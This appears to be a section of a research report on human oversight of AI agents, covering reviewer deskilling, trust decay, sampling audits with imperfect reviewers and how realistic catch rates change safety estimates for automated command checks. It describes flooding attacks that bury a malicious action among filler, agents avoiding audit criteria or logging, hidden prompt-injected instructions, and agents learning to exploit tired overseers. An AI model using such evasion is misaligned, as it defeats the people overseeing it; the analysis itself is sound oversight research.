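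Recchia and colleagues' most useful recommendation is to compare every oversight method with simply accepting the model's answer. In some debate experiments, the AI adviser is made to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so anyone who always accepts its answer is right only 50% of the time. Real systems are right far more often. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had helped human judges be more accurate than an advanced model that was free to choose its own answer.

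### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Much of the debate about lost skill concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

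The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors did both sets, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, so these figures are not catch rates. But if the true share of patients with adenomas stayed the same, the doctors' catch rate fell by about a fifth, for example from 80% to 63%.

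Budzyń and colleagues did not assign doctors to use AI or avoid it, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see patients on their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but more than a third of the examinations had no recorded reason. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

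The colonoscopies done with AI point the same way. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the system arrived, though the difference could be due to chance. In randomised trials, AI had raised the rate by about eight percentage points. A change in patients or workload would lower the rate with or without AI, whereas a loss of unaided skill should matter less when AI is there to help. Budzyń and colleagues instead use the figure to suggest that AI may have looked too good in earlier trials, partly because exposure to it had made doctors worse at the unaided colonoscopies used for comparison.

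The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. The men's drop could be due to chance. The women started with an unusually high rate, so some of their drop may be regression to the mean, the tendency of exceptional results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Budzyń and colleagues mention this possibility for the centres that started with the highest rates.

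Even if AI did cause the fall, "lost skill" may be the wrong name for it. These doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation", in which doctors spend less effort on spotting growths and more on tasks such as exposing the whole bowel wall. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for well-designed trials.

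### Studies that found no loss, or a gain

A larger Norwegian trial, with Mori again as a co-author, did not find a lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

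| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their four-point gain after they stopped using it disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, so they hadn't lost skill, but they hadn't clearly learned from the system either. The experienced doctors barely changed at any stage. Across all 13 doctors, the uncertainty range excludes a lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate.

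The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Polish decline may also have involved mainly small growths, which the Norwegian measure does not count. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in Poland was almost the same before and after AI was introduced.

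Other studies are more encouraging but offer weaker evidence. Pedersen and colleagues describe work by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection rates held up over three years. An editorial on that work, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it "a reassuring signal", though ordinary learning over that time could hide a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later results for doctors who had trained with AI, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

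Outside colonoscopy, the evidence is mostly what people say about their own work. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), clinicians who plan radiation treatment described losing some of their ability to make and check plans by hand. One worried about "losing our instincts", and others had adopted habits to keep their judgement sharp. Such accounts can help spot a problem, but people can easily misjudge changes in their own skill.

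Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu on how experienced developers oversee coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also felt distant from code they had to review. These shortcuts look more like over-trust than lost skill, and they don't show whether the same developers could have done better a year earlier.

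### Can better design protect reviewers?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that, because of the way companies build agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more text and actions than its user can follow, so the user starts to rely on summaries and loses track of the project's current state. This and a lack of practice make the next approval harder to judge.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success when it trains its agents, a tired or trusting user rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later versions of the agent then make careful review harder still, even if no developer intends this. The language model exploited the same weakness in the Codenames experiment with a biased overseer, but here the overseer's flaw can grow during training. They present this loop as a risk and do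 not claim to have observed it in a deployed agent.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise a series of actions. The distinction is fair, but it does not settle whether the damage lasts, and the Norwegian trial is some evidence that it may not.

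They propose moving reviewers between tasks, having them regularly work without AI, and ensuring that the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from it. They also suggest planting known errors and treating missed ones as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a change of task or retraining. Reviewers could record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.

The support for these remedies varies. For rotation, Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment on switching tasks between people and machines, and a 2013 study of boredom among people who supervise several unmanned vehicles. Parasuraman and colleagues' 1992 report describes an experiment in which people switched between manual and automated control every ten minutes. Automating one task improved performance on the others at first, and people did the automated task as well as before when they took it back. But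 ten minutes without practice is too short to test skill loss.

Unassisted practice is sensible, and van de Sande and colleagues also recommend it, but the Polish study is a reason not to rely on it too heavily. After AI arrived, the doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more practice than most employers would schedule. If AI caused the decline, that much practice did not prevent it. It may matter more whether people treat unaided work as a test of their own ability or as a day when the usual help is missing.

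The case for separate roles rests on reasoning about incentives. Mitchell and colleagues cite only the 2024 analysis by Sterz and colleagues for it, which is not a trial. Separation would also have a drawback, because the programmer who benefits from an agent's work is often the person who understands it best. An independent reviewer might be less eager to approve a command but worse at recognising a dangerous one.

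### Adding trust and skill to a simulated overseer

A simulated overseer could represent trust as the share of actions that the reviewer approves without reading. Two simple rules would make it change with experience:

After an action that seems fine: new trust = trust + gain × (1 − trust)

After an error that the reviewer notices: new trust = trust × (1 − loss)

Suppose trust starts at 50%, the gain is 0.01 and the reviewer catches 80% of the harmful actions they read. The catch rate then starts at 40%. After 100 actions that seem fine, trust has risen to 82% and the catch rate has fallen to about 15%.

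A harmful action that the reviewer misses also raises trust, because it seems fine to the reviewer. If an agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 actions and the reviewer notices 15, the agent appears 98.5% reliable when it is really 90% reliable. A simulation that updated trust on the agent's true record would make reviewers recover from over-trust too easily.

These rules are still too simple to reproduce Parasuraman and colleagues' results. The gain would have to be smaller when the agent's reliability varies, and trust would have to impair review less when the reviewer has no other work. Both changes would be easy to add, although it would be hard to choose the numbers for them.

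Skill needs a separate setting that changes over months. One option is to lower sensitivity for each month of assisted work and let it recover with unaided practice. If sensitivity fell by 0.05 a month, a reviewer who started at 2.5 would be at 1.9 after a year. With false alarms held at 5%, their catch rate would fall from 80% to about 60%.

The studies provide some of the values such a model needs, mostly for tasks other than reviewing agents.

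| Setting | What the studies measured | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Time until complacency appears | About 20 minutes in a flight simulation | Whether it keeps growing over weeks |
| Effect of wrong advice | Accuracy 35 to 60 points lower than with correct advice, among radiologists | The effect of an agent's plan or summary on a programmer |
| Trust gained per correct action | No direct estimate | The size of the gain, and how it depends on consistency |
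| Trust lost after an error | Partial recovery after the automation failed completely | The effect of a single error, and how long it lasts |
| Skill lost over months | A fall of about a fifth in Poland, and no lasting loss in Norway | The monthly rate, and any loss among programmers |
| Recovery through practice | No direct estimate | How much unaided work a reviewer needs |

A company could start to fill these gaps by planting harmful commands in the same programmers' work when they first get an agent and again after three and six months. Each time, it could tell a randomly chosen half that the agent had recently made a serious mistake. If the warning restored their original catch rate, over-trust would be the likely cause of any decline. If they read every prompt and still missed more of the commands than at the start, they would probably have lost skill.

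## Sampling audits by reviewers who miss things

A company that cannot have people review every action of its AI agents can have reviewers check a random sample of finished work and estimate what share of all the work is harmful. Financial auditors have long used samples this way. Their conclusions can be wrong because the sample was unrepresentative by chance or because the auditor missed something, and a larger sample reduces only the first kind of error.

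### Sampling risk and human error

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for auditors of US public companies. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, defines *sampling risk* as the chance that a sample leads to a different conclusion than checking every item would. *Nonsampling risk* covers everything else, including an auditor reading a document and missing the error in it. Checking every document would not remove this risk. The international standard makes the same distinction, as IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022) shows.

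One example in the US standard concerns a $1 million account in which the auditor can tolerate $50,000 of misstatement. The errors in the sample, scaled up to the whole account, come to $10,000, so the auditor may be reasonably confident that the true figure is below $50,000. But Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the auditor recognised misstatements at that rate, the best estimate of the true figure would be about $73,500.

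Auditors probably do much better than that. The PCAOB holds that planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible, and the formula in the standard's appendix assumes this. Safety estimates that assume a perfect reviewer make the same simplification.

That formula multiplies the chances that successive checks fail. Suppose a client's own controls miss half of all large misstatements and the auditor's broader comparisons miss 30% of the rest. The auditor can then accept a 33% chance that the detailed sample fails too, because the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.33, or about 5%. The calculation is correct only if each figure describes the misstatements that the earlier checks missed, which are probably harder to find than average. An auditor who uses average figures will underestimate the risk, as nuclear analysts do when they ignore dependence between two checkers.

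### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen actions and find nothing harmful. If a share p of all actions is harmful, the probability that all 300 are harmless is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This probability is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. If the harmful share were higher, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time, so 1% is the 95% upper limit on that share. For a clean sample, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items checked. The PCAOB uses similar reasoning when it accepts 60 items without a deviation as support for a limit of 5%.

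If reviewers catch only a fraction h of the harmful actions they see, each action produces a finding with probability p × h instead of p. The limit becomes:

Upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ (number of items × h)

At h = 0.136, 300 clean items support a limit of 7.3% rather than 1%, and a 1% limit requires about 2,200 clean items. The table assumes that someone rechecks every flagged action, so false alarms don't count as findings.

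| Catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Limit after 300 clean items | Clean items needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Perfect reviewer | 1.0% | 300 |
| 67% | Players in the command-approval game | 1.5% | 450 |
| 30% | Medical peer reviewers | 3.3% | 1,000 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's paid testers | 7.3% | 2,200 |
| 5% | The same testers after 50 or more prompts | 20% | 6,000 |

Giving reviewers more items can lower their catch rate. If a company gave its reviewers 2,200 items and their catch rate fell from 13.6% to 5% as a result, a clean sample would support a limit of 2.7% instead of 1%. Hiring more reviewers would be safer than giving the same people longer sessions.

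Another reason to use many reviewers is that the formula assumes each reviewer's misses are independent. Anthropic's result is also consistent with 13.6% of people reading everything carefully and the rest reading nothing. In that case, a single reviewer would report a clean sample at least 86% of the time, even if every action in it were harmful. With one reviewer, no sample size would give a 95% limit. The company would need at least 21 reviewers to bring the chance that none of them was reading below 5% (0.864²¹ is about 4.6%).

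Auditors can estimate h, the share of harmful items that reviewers catch, by planting items they know are harmful. Anthropic's testers stopped 143 of 1,053 commands, which gives a 95% range for h of about 11.5% to 15.6%. With h in that range, finding no harm in 300 items puts the upper limit on the share of harmful items between 6.4% and 8.6%. The range for h allows for chance but not for differences between the testers' work and an audit, where people know their job is to find harm.

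A company would therefore do better to plant items in the audit itself. If its reviewers found 20 of 50 planted actions, h would be 40%, with a range of roughly 26% to 54%. After 300 other items without a finding, the limit would be between 1.9% and 3.8%. This is much less precise than a 1% limit appears, but it is based on measuring the reviewers who did the audit.

### Correcting for known error rates

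When reviewers do flag some items, the flagged share mixes real catches with false alarms. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for the same problem in disease screening. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how it works. In the terms used for reviewers:

True share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

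Suppose reviewers flag 80 of 1,000 actions, and planted items have shown that they catch 60% of harmful actions and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. The estimated harmful share is (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05), or about 5.5%. Of the roughly 55 harmful actions, the reviewers caught 33 and missed 22. The other 47 flags were false alarms.

The formula's results can be very uncertain. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 (5.3%) pregnant participants in a study in East Africa. In a separate validation study, the test caught 94% of infections and gave a false positive for one of 32 people without HIV. The corrected estimate of HIV prevalence is 2.4%. It would have been 5.7% if none of the 32 had tested positive, and −1% if two had.

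About four-fifths of the variance behind the standard error of 3.7 percentage points comes from having only 32 people without HIV in the validation study. When harm is rare, a company therefore needs to measure its reviewers' false alarm rate very precisely, or have someone recheck every flag so that the rate is close to zero.

Researchers have started to apply the correction to AI models that grade other models' work. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) combines it with confidence intervals. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the variance of the corrected estimate grows with the inverse square of the gap between the catch rate and the false alarm rate. A reviewer with a catch rate of 13.6% and an assumed false alarm rate of 3% has a gap of 0.106. For the same flagged share, the margin of error is about nine times as wide as for a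 perfect reviewer, and uncertainty in the two rates would widen it further.

In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates for one film catalogue were below zero because the estimate of the AI judge's false alarm rate was based on only three labelled items. Such impossible results are still useful as a warning. According to Edwards and colleagues, they can mean that the assumed error rates do not apply to the sample, for example because they come from a different population.

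The correction is also useless when the check flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that caught about a fifth of the defects in the work of customer-transaction agents. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, so the formula gave a defect rate of zero or less, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. In such cases, the upper limit of 3 ÷ (number of items × h) is more informative because it shows how much harm the check could have missed.

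### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Companies can also estimate the number of undetected items without planting any. Ecologists count fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, *capture–recapture*, works for errors too:

Estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

If reviewer A finds 30 harmful actions, reviewer B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. This assumes that A, who found 18 of B's 24 (75%), also found 75% of all the harmful actions, so that A's 30 are 75% of the total. The two reviewers found 36 different actions between them, so about four remain undetected.

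This estimate assumes that A is no more likely to find an action because B found it. Suppose there are 20 further harmful actions of a kind that neither reviewer can recognise. The lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 40 when the true total is 60. Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low, and the error can't be detected from the two lists. If the reviewers have complementary skills, the estimate is too high, because their lists overlap less than they would by chance.

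Anthropic's study can be used to test the method because the true number of dangerous commands, 1,053, is known. The testers stopped 143 and auto mode blocked 937, with 137 stopped by both. The estimated total is therefore 143 × 937 ÷ 137, or about 978. Together they stopped 943, so the estimate implies that about 35 commands got past both, but the real number was 110.

The total is only 7% too low, but the number of undetected commands, which matters most for safety, is too low by a factor of three. A slight dependence between auto mode's misses and people's misses caused this error. Auto mode missed 12.1% of the commands that people missed, compared with 11.0% of all commands. In the THERP formula, d is therefore about 0.01, well below the 0.05 that nuclear analysts use for "low" dependence.

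The estimate is so sensitive because it relies heavily on the six commands that only the testers stopped. Auto mode missed 11.0% of all commands. If it had missed the same share of the commands the testers caught, only the testers would have stopped about 16, and the estimate would have been close to the truth. Some of the shortfall may be luck, but the example suggests treating such an estimate as a minimum when both reviewers probably find the same things easy to catch.

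### Harm that a random sample misses

If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. A perfect reviewer would need to check about 30,000 actions for a 95% chance of finding one, and a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions would need to check about 220,000. Even if a sample of 300 from a million actions turns up no harmful ones, nearly 10,000 of the million could be harmful. That may be acceptable if each one overwrites a scratch file, but not if each one deletes a customer database.

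Under the auditing standard AS 2315, auditors should individually examine every item that could cause unacceptable damage on its own and sample the rest. An AI company could likewise have people review every irreversible change to a production system and sample the routine edits, as long as it has a reliable way to identify the irreversible changes.

Sampling single actions also works poorly when the harm is spread over many of them. Suppose an agent leaks data in three steps that look harmless separately, and a reviewer would recognise the leak only after seeing all three. A 1% random sample of actions has a one-in-a-million chance of containing all three. If they happen in the same session, a 1% random sample of whole sessions has a one-in-a-hundred chance. Sessions take longer to read, so the company could review fewer of them, but the reviewer would be more likely to see all three steps.

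The worst case is harm that is missing from the records being sampled. The PCAOB gives the example of a company that omits purchases from its accounts. However many recorded purchases auditors check, they won't find the missing ones, so they may look at later cash payments instead. A sample of permission prompts leaves out every command that a standing rule allowed without a prompt, and a sample of an agent's logged commands leaves out anything the agent did without logging it. To find such actions, reviewers would have to start from a separate record, such as network traffic or a list of changed files.

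### What targeted samples gain and lose

Reviewers can find more by checking the riskiest items first. The PCAOB does this when it inspects audit firms. In 2025, at each of the "Big Four" US firms, it chose 48 audits because they seemed risky and another 12 at random, and a special team picked four to study particular topics. The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The following counts are totals from the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) and 2026 reports on Ernst & Young and KPMG.

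| Inspection year | Deficient among audits chosen for risk | Deficient among other audits |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 47 of 171 (27%) | 12 of 59 (20%) |
| 2025 | 19 of 192 (10%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |

In 2025, targeting found deficient audits at six times the rate of the other methods. In 2023 its rate was only about 1.4 times theirs, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The value of targeting therefore depends on how well the inspectors can predict where the problems are, which can change from year to year.

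Results from a targeted sample don't describe the full set of cases, and the PCAOB states that its selection is not a representative sample of a firm's audits. Targeting also overlooks any risk that the selectors did not think of, and an AI system that worked out the criteria could keep its harmful actions outside them. Some random selection guards against these problems, which is presumably why the PCAOB keeps it, though 12 audits per firm are too few for a precise estimate.

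A company can combine the two methods if it keeps their results separate. Suppose an automated check flags 1,000 of 100,000 actions, and perfect reviewers examine all of these and find 50 harmful ones. They also check 300 random actions from the other 99,000 and find nothing. The upper limit for the unflagged actions is about 1%, or 980 harmful actions, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about actions the check did not flag. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of the harmful actions they examined, the limit would be about 7,200. Reviewers who examine only flagged actions may find many problems and still know very little about the total number of harmful actions.

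### What inspections of auditors measure

Regulators' inspections show how well professional auditors do their work. IFIAR's *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) collects results from audit regulators in 52 jurisdictions. They found at least one significant departure from auditing standards in 35% of the listed-company audits they inspected at the six largest audit networks. Thomson Reuters' *Global Audit Regulators Report Slight Rise in Inspection Findings in 2025 Survey* gives the count as 292 of 836 audits. The rate fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022, then rose again.

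Results vary widely between groups of firms. Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026) reports that in the 2025 US inspections, the combined deficiency rate was 8% for the Big Four, compared with 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton. The PCAOB put the rate across all the firms it inspected at 39% in 2024. For audits of brokerage firms, Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) gives a rate of 66% in 2025. In the UK, CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026) reports that 79% of 116 inspected audits needed no more than limited improvements.

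A deficiency means that the auditor did too little work to support the opinion. The accounts may still be correct, so these figures do not mean that auditors miss a third of errors. Similarly, a programmer who approves a command without reading it is overseeing poorly even if the command is harmless. In two of Ernst & Young's three deficient audits in 2025, the firm had relied on a review by the client's own staff without evaluating what those reviewers did.

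Companies correct their accounts much less often than inspectors find deficiencies. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the CAQ, an audit industry body, notes that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. This isn't a miss rate either, because inspectors look at only parts of each audit and have no direct access to the company's books, so they often cannot tell whether the accounts are wrong.

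Deficiency rates also depend on which audits the regulator chooses to inspect. FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) describes a more risk-based approach at the UK regulator. If this leads inspectors to pick riskier audits, the share with good results could fall even if auditors work as well as before.

Inspectors, like other reviewers, miss things. The Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the probability of such a fall by chance at 1 in 14,000. Earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. The article's admittedly speculative explanation is that the regulator has become more lenient, after a year in which its own overseer replaced most of its board and cut its budget.

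The PCAOB selected almost the same numbers of audits for risk and at random in both years, so a change in that mix can't explain the fall. It is hard to say more without knowing what share of deficient audits the inspectors catch. If a quarter of the audits were deficient in both years, the published rates imply that inspectors reported 80% of the deficient ones in 2024 and 32% in 2025. If inspectors reported 80% in both years, the true deficiency rate fell from 25% to 10%. A second team could help separate these explanations by inspecting some of the same audits without seeing the first team's findings, although it would share any blind spots that come from the inspectors' common training.

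## How far realistic reviewers change a safety estimate

A second check, such as a programmer backing up an automated check, adds safety only by catching harm that the first one missed. The two checks' separate catch rates aren't enough to calculate how much safety it adds. Anthropic's study with paid testers is unusually useful because it also reports how many dangerous commands auto mode allowed but the testers stopped. These counts let us compare different assumptions about the reviewer with what people did.

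### The same scheme with different reviewers

Suppose a person reviews every command that auto mode's check allows. This is stricter than Anthropic's default, in which nobody reviews those commands. In the study, the check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers stopped 6 of those, so 110 of the 1,053 (10.4%) got past both.

| Assumption about the reviewer | Dangerous commands that get past both |
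|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% |
| Catches 90%, independently of the check | 1.1% |
| Catches 13.6%, independently of the check | 9.5% |
| Catches nothing | 11.0% |
| What the testers did | 10.4% |

The estimate with an independent 90% reviewer is too low by a factor of more than nine. Both pessimistic assumptions give estimates within one percentage point of the result, and the estimate that assumes people catch nothing is slightly closer.

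The 13.6% figure is too generous because the testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large, so the commands the check missed were probably harder for people to recognise too. The dependence d in THERP's formula is about 0.6 with the person as the second checker, which is above THERP's "high" level. The same counts gave only 0.01 with the automated check as the second checker. The testers stopped about ten fewer of the check's misses than independence predicts. Those ten are most of what the testers could have added, but very few compared with the 937 commands the check caught itself.

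The testers caught only six of the commands that the check missed, so the 95% range for their catch rate on those commands is wide, from about 2% to 11%. The share of all commands missed by both the check and the person still varies only between 9.8% and 10.8%, because the person can affect only the 11% that the check missed. The 95% range should be wider if the study reused a small set of commands, since a few unusual ones could then account for most of the misses.

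The testers and the check also judged the commands separately. A person who knew that the check had already allowed a command might read it less carefully. They would also see fewer dangerous commands, which tends to make people more reluctant to object. Both effects would move the result towards 11.0%.

### Changing one thing at a time

Each row of the next table changes one assumption behind the 10.4%. Where the reviewer's overall catch rate changes, their catch rate on what the check misses is assumed to stay at 38% of the overall rate, as in the study (5.2 ÷ 13.6).

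| Change | Dangerous commands that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 10.4% |
| The reviewer is early in the session (17% overall catch rate) | 10.3% |
| The reviewer has seen 50 or more prompts (5%) | 10.8% |
| The reviewer sees only half of the commands that the check allows | 10.7% |
| Threats are as common as in the command-approval game (67%) | 8.2% |
| The check misses 7% instead of 11% | 6.6% |
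| The check misses 17% | 16.1% |
| The reviewer makes the final decision on a tenth of the check's blocks | 18.0% |

Session length matters surprisingly little. The testers' catch rate fell by more than two-thirds, but this changes the result by only half a point.

The share of commands that the person sees matters about as little. Going from no human review to full review lowers the share that gets through by only 0.6 points. Full review is also unrealistic, since Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. If full review tired the reviewer as much as 50 prompts tired the testers, 10.8% would get through, slightly more than the 10.7% for an alert reviewer who sees half the commands. The upside-down U from Turan's capacity model is still there, but it is less than a tenth of a point high.

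Of the three human factors, prevalence has the largest effect. The 8.2% figure probably exaggerates this effect, because the game's players were warned about threats and had no other work to do. Anthropic's study didn't vary prevalence, so it can't show how much prevalence alone contributes. Making harm rarer than in the study can't push the share of harmful commands that get through above 11.0%, but it greatly reduces how many get through. Among 100,000 commands, about 10 harmful ones would get through if 1 in 1,000 were harmful, and about 1 if 1 in 10,000 were.

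The quality of the automated check matters much more than the reviewer's alertness. The 7% miss rate comes from Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, and the 17% from Anthropic's 52 real cases. In Apollo's tests, the miss rate was 12% before Anthropic gave the check more information about the projects it protects. When Apollo used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved check caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If the check in the example improved as much, that would prevent several times as much harm as the human reviewer does.

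### A reviewer who can overrule the check

The largest increase in the table comes from letting the reviewer override the automated check. When auto mode blocks a command, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for approval. In Anthropic's study, the testers approved 800 of the 937 commands the check blocked. If they had the final say on every block and decided as they did in the study, 86.4% of dangerous commands would get through, the same as with no automated check.

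If the reviewers decided on only a tenth of the blocks, they would let through about 80 more commands, for a total of 190. Once they decided on about 1 block in 130, the harm would outweigh the benefit of their 6 catches.

These figures are probably too pessimistic. A message that the check has blocked something is a warning, and code reviewers in the experiments by Braz and colleagues found many more flaws after a warning. Such messages are also rarer than permission prompts, with blocks in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto, so users have less reason to dismiss them by reflex. Even so, the risk is serious enough to justify removing the choice for some actions. Anthropic designed the check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

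### When realism hardly matters

The assumption about the reviewer can change the estimate by at most the share of harmful actions that the other checks miss and the person sees. In the example, this limit is 11 percentage points. With no automated check, it would be 100 points, and session length alone would move the result from 83% to 95%. If the other checks missed only one harmful action in 1,000, the results for a perfect reviewer and a useless one would differ by only 0.1 points. That difference is still important when the harm is catastrophic, because assuming a perfect reviewer reduces a small estimated risk to zero.

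Realism also matters less when people can undo the damage. Suppose an automated check allows 100,000 commands, and 100 of them each overwrite a file that takes ten minutes to restore. A reviewer who catches 5% of the 100 leaves about 16 hours of repairs, and one who catches 90% leaves under two. But reading 100,000 commands at five seconds each takes about 139 hours, so either reviewer would spend more time than they save. This argument holds only if someone notices the damage while a backup still exists.

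If a safety estimate assumes that the human reviewer catches nothing, a tired, hurried or over-trusting reviewer can't make it worse unless they can overrule the check. In the example, that estimate would be 11.0%.

### The case for simulation

A simulated overseer can expose weaknesses that an ordinary trial would probably miss. Turan used the capacity model to study a flooding attack, in which an attacker hides one malicious action among harmless filler actions to wear the reviewer down. The simulated reviewer had a capacity of 25. When the automated check escalated 88% of routine actions, an attack with 50 filler actions succeeded 40% of the time. When the check escalated 26%, the attack did not succeed until it included about 100 filler actions.

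Critics can reply that the result depends on the assumed numbers. With the testers' catch rates instead of Turan's perfect fresh reviewer, the malicious command would get past the reviewer about 83% of the time early in a session and about 95% after 50 or more prompts. Escalating fewer actions would then prevent at most 12 of every 100 attacks, and the attacker would hardly need the filler. Flooding would still help the attacker, as Turan's model predicts, but the model would greatly overstate how much escalating fewer actions helps. Turan suggests fitting the fatigue curve to real reviewers as a next step.

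Testers can partly avoid this problem by first calculating the catch rate that the decision requires. Suppose a company wants no more than 5% of dangerous commands to get through. If its check misses 11% of them, the reviewer has to catch about 55% of those misses. The testers caught about 5%, with an upper limit of 11%. The game players' catch rate, reduced in the same proportion as before, is still only about 26%. The company can therefore reject the scheme without knowing the exact shape of the reviewers' fatigue curves.

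Another objection is that people review some decisions more carefully than others, which a single "degraded human" doesn't capture. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. A simulated overseer fitted to how users respond to permission prompts would review plans just as carelessly.

Reviewing plans could have a large effect. Suppose half of the 110 commands that got past both checks would have been visible in a plan, and users rejected 40% of those plans, close to their usual rate. This would stop 22 more commands and lower the share that gets through to 8.4%. Plan review would then stop more than three times as many commands as the permission prompts, where the testers stopped 6. A simulation therefore needs separate catch rates for plans and commands, so its designers have to assume more numbers.

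### The case for measuring people

Planted items can reveal things that a model's designer would not have thought to include, such as how rarely the testers stopped the commands that the check had missed.

The drawback is the number of sessions required. Only 116 of Anthropic's 1,053 sessions can be used to measure what a person adds to the check, because the check had already caught the command in the rest. A tester could use fewer sessions by planting only commands that the check is known to miss. Measuring a 5% catch rate to within about three percentage points would then take roughly 200 sessions instead of 1,900.

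The result would also go out of date whenever the company improved the check. If the improved check caught the more obvious half of its earlier misses, the rest would probably be harder for people to catch too. The old human catch rate would then be too high for the remaining misses, even if the reviewers hadn't changed.

### The case for assuming zero

Assuming that people catch nothing requires no data about them, and a company can't adjust the assumption to get a better result. In the example, the assumption was off by only 0.6 points. It also protects against what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do it.

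However, pessimism about human reviewers could lead companies to rely more on AI checks, which also fail. In Ji and colleagues' test with ambiguous requests, auto mode's check missed 70% of the unsafe actions it examined. In the Trajectory Labs test, hidden malicious instructions succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19% of the time when it had full access and no reviewer, and 5.8% of the time with the Auto-review system. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which may do better.

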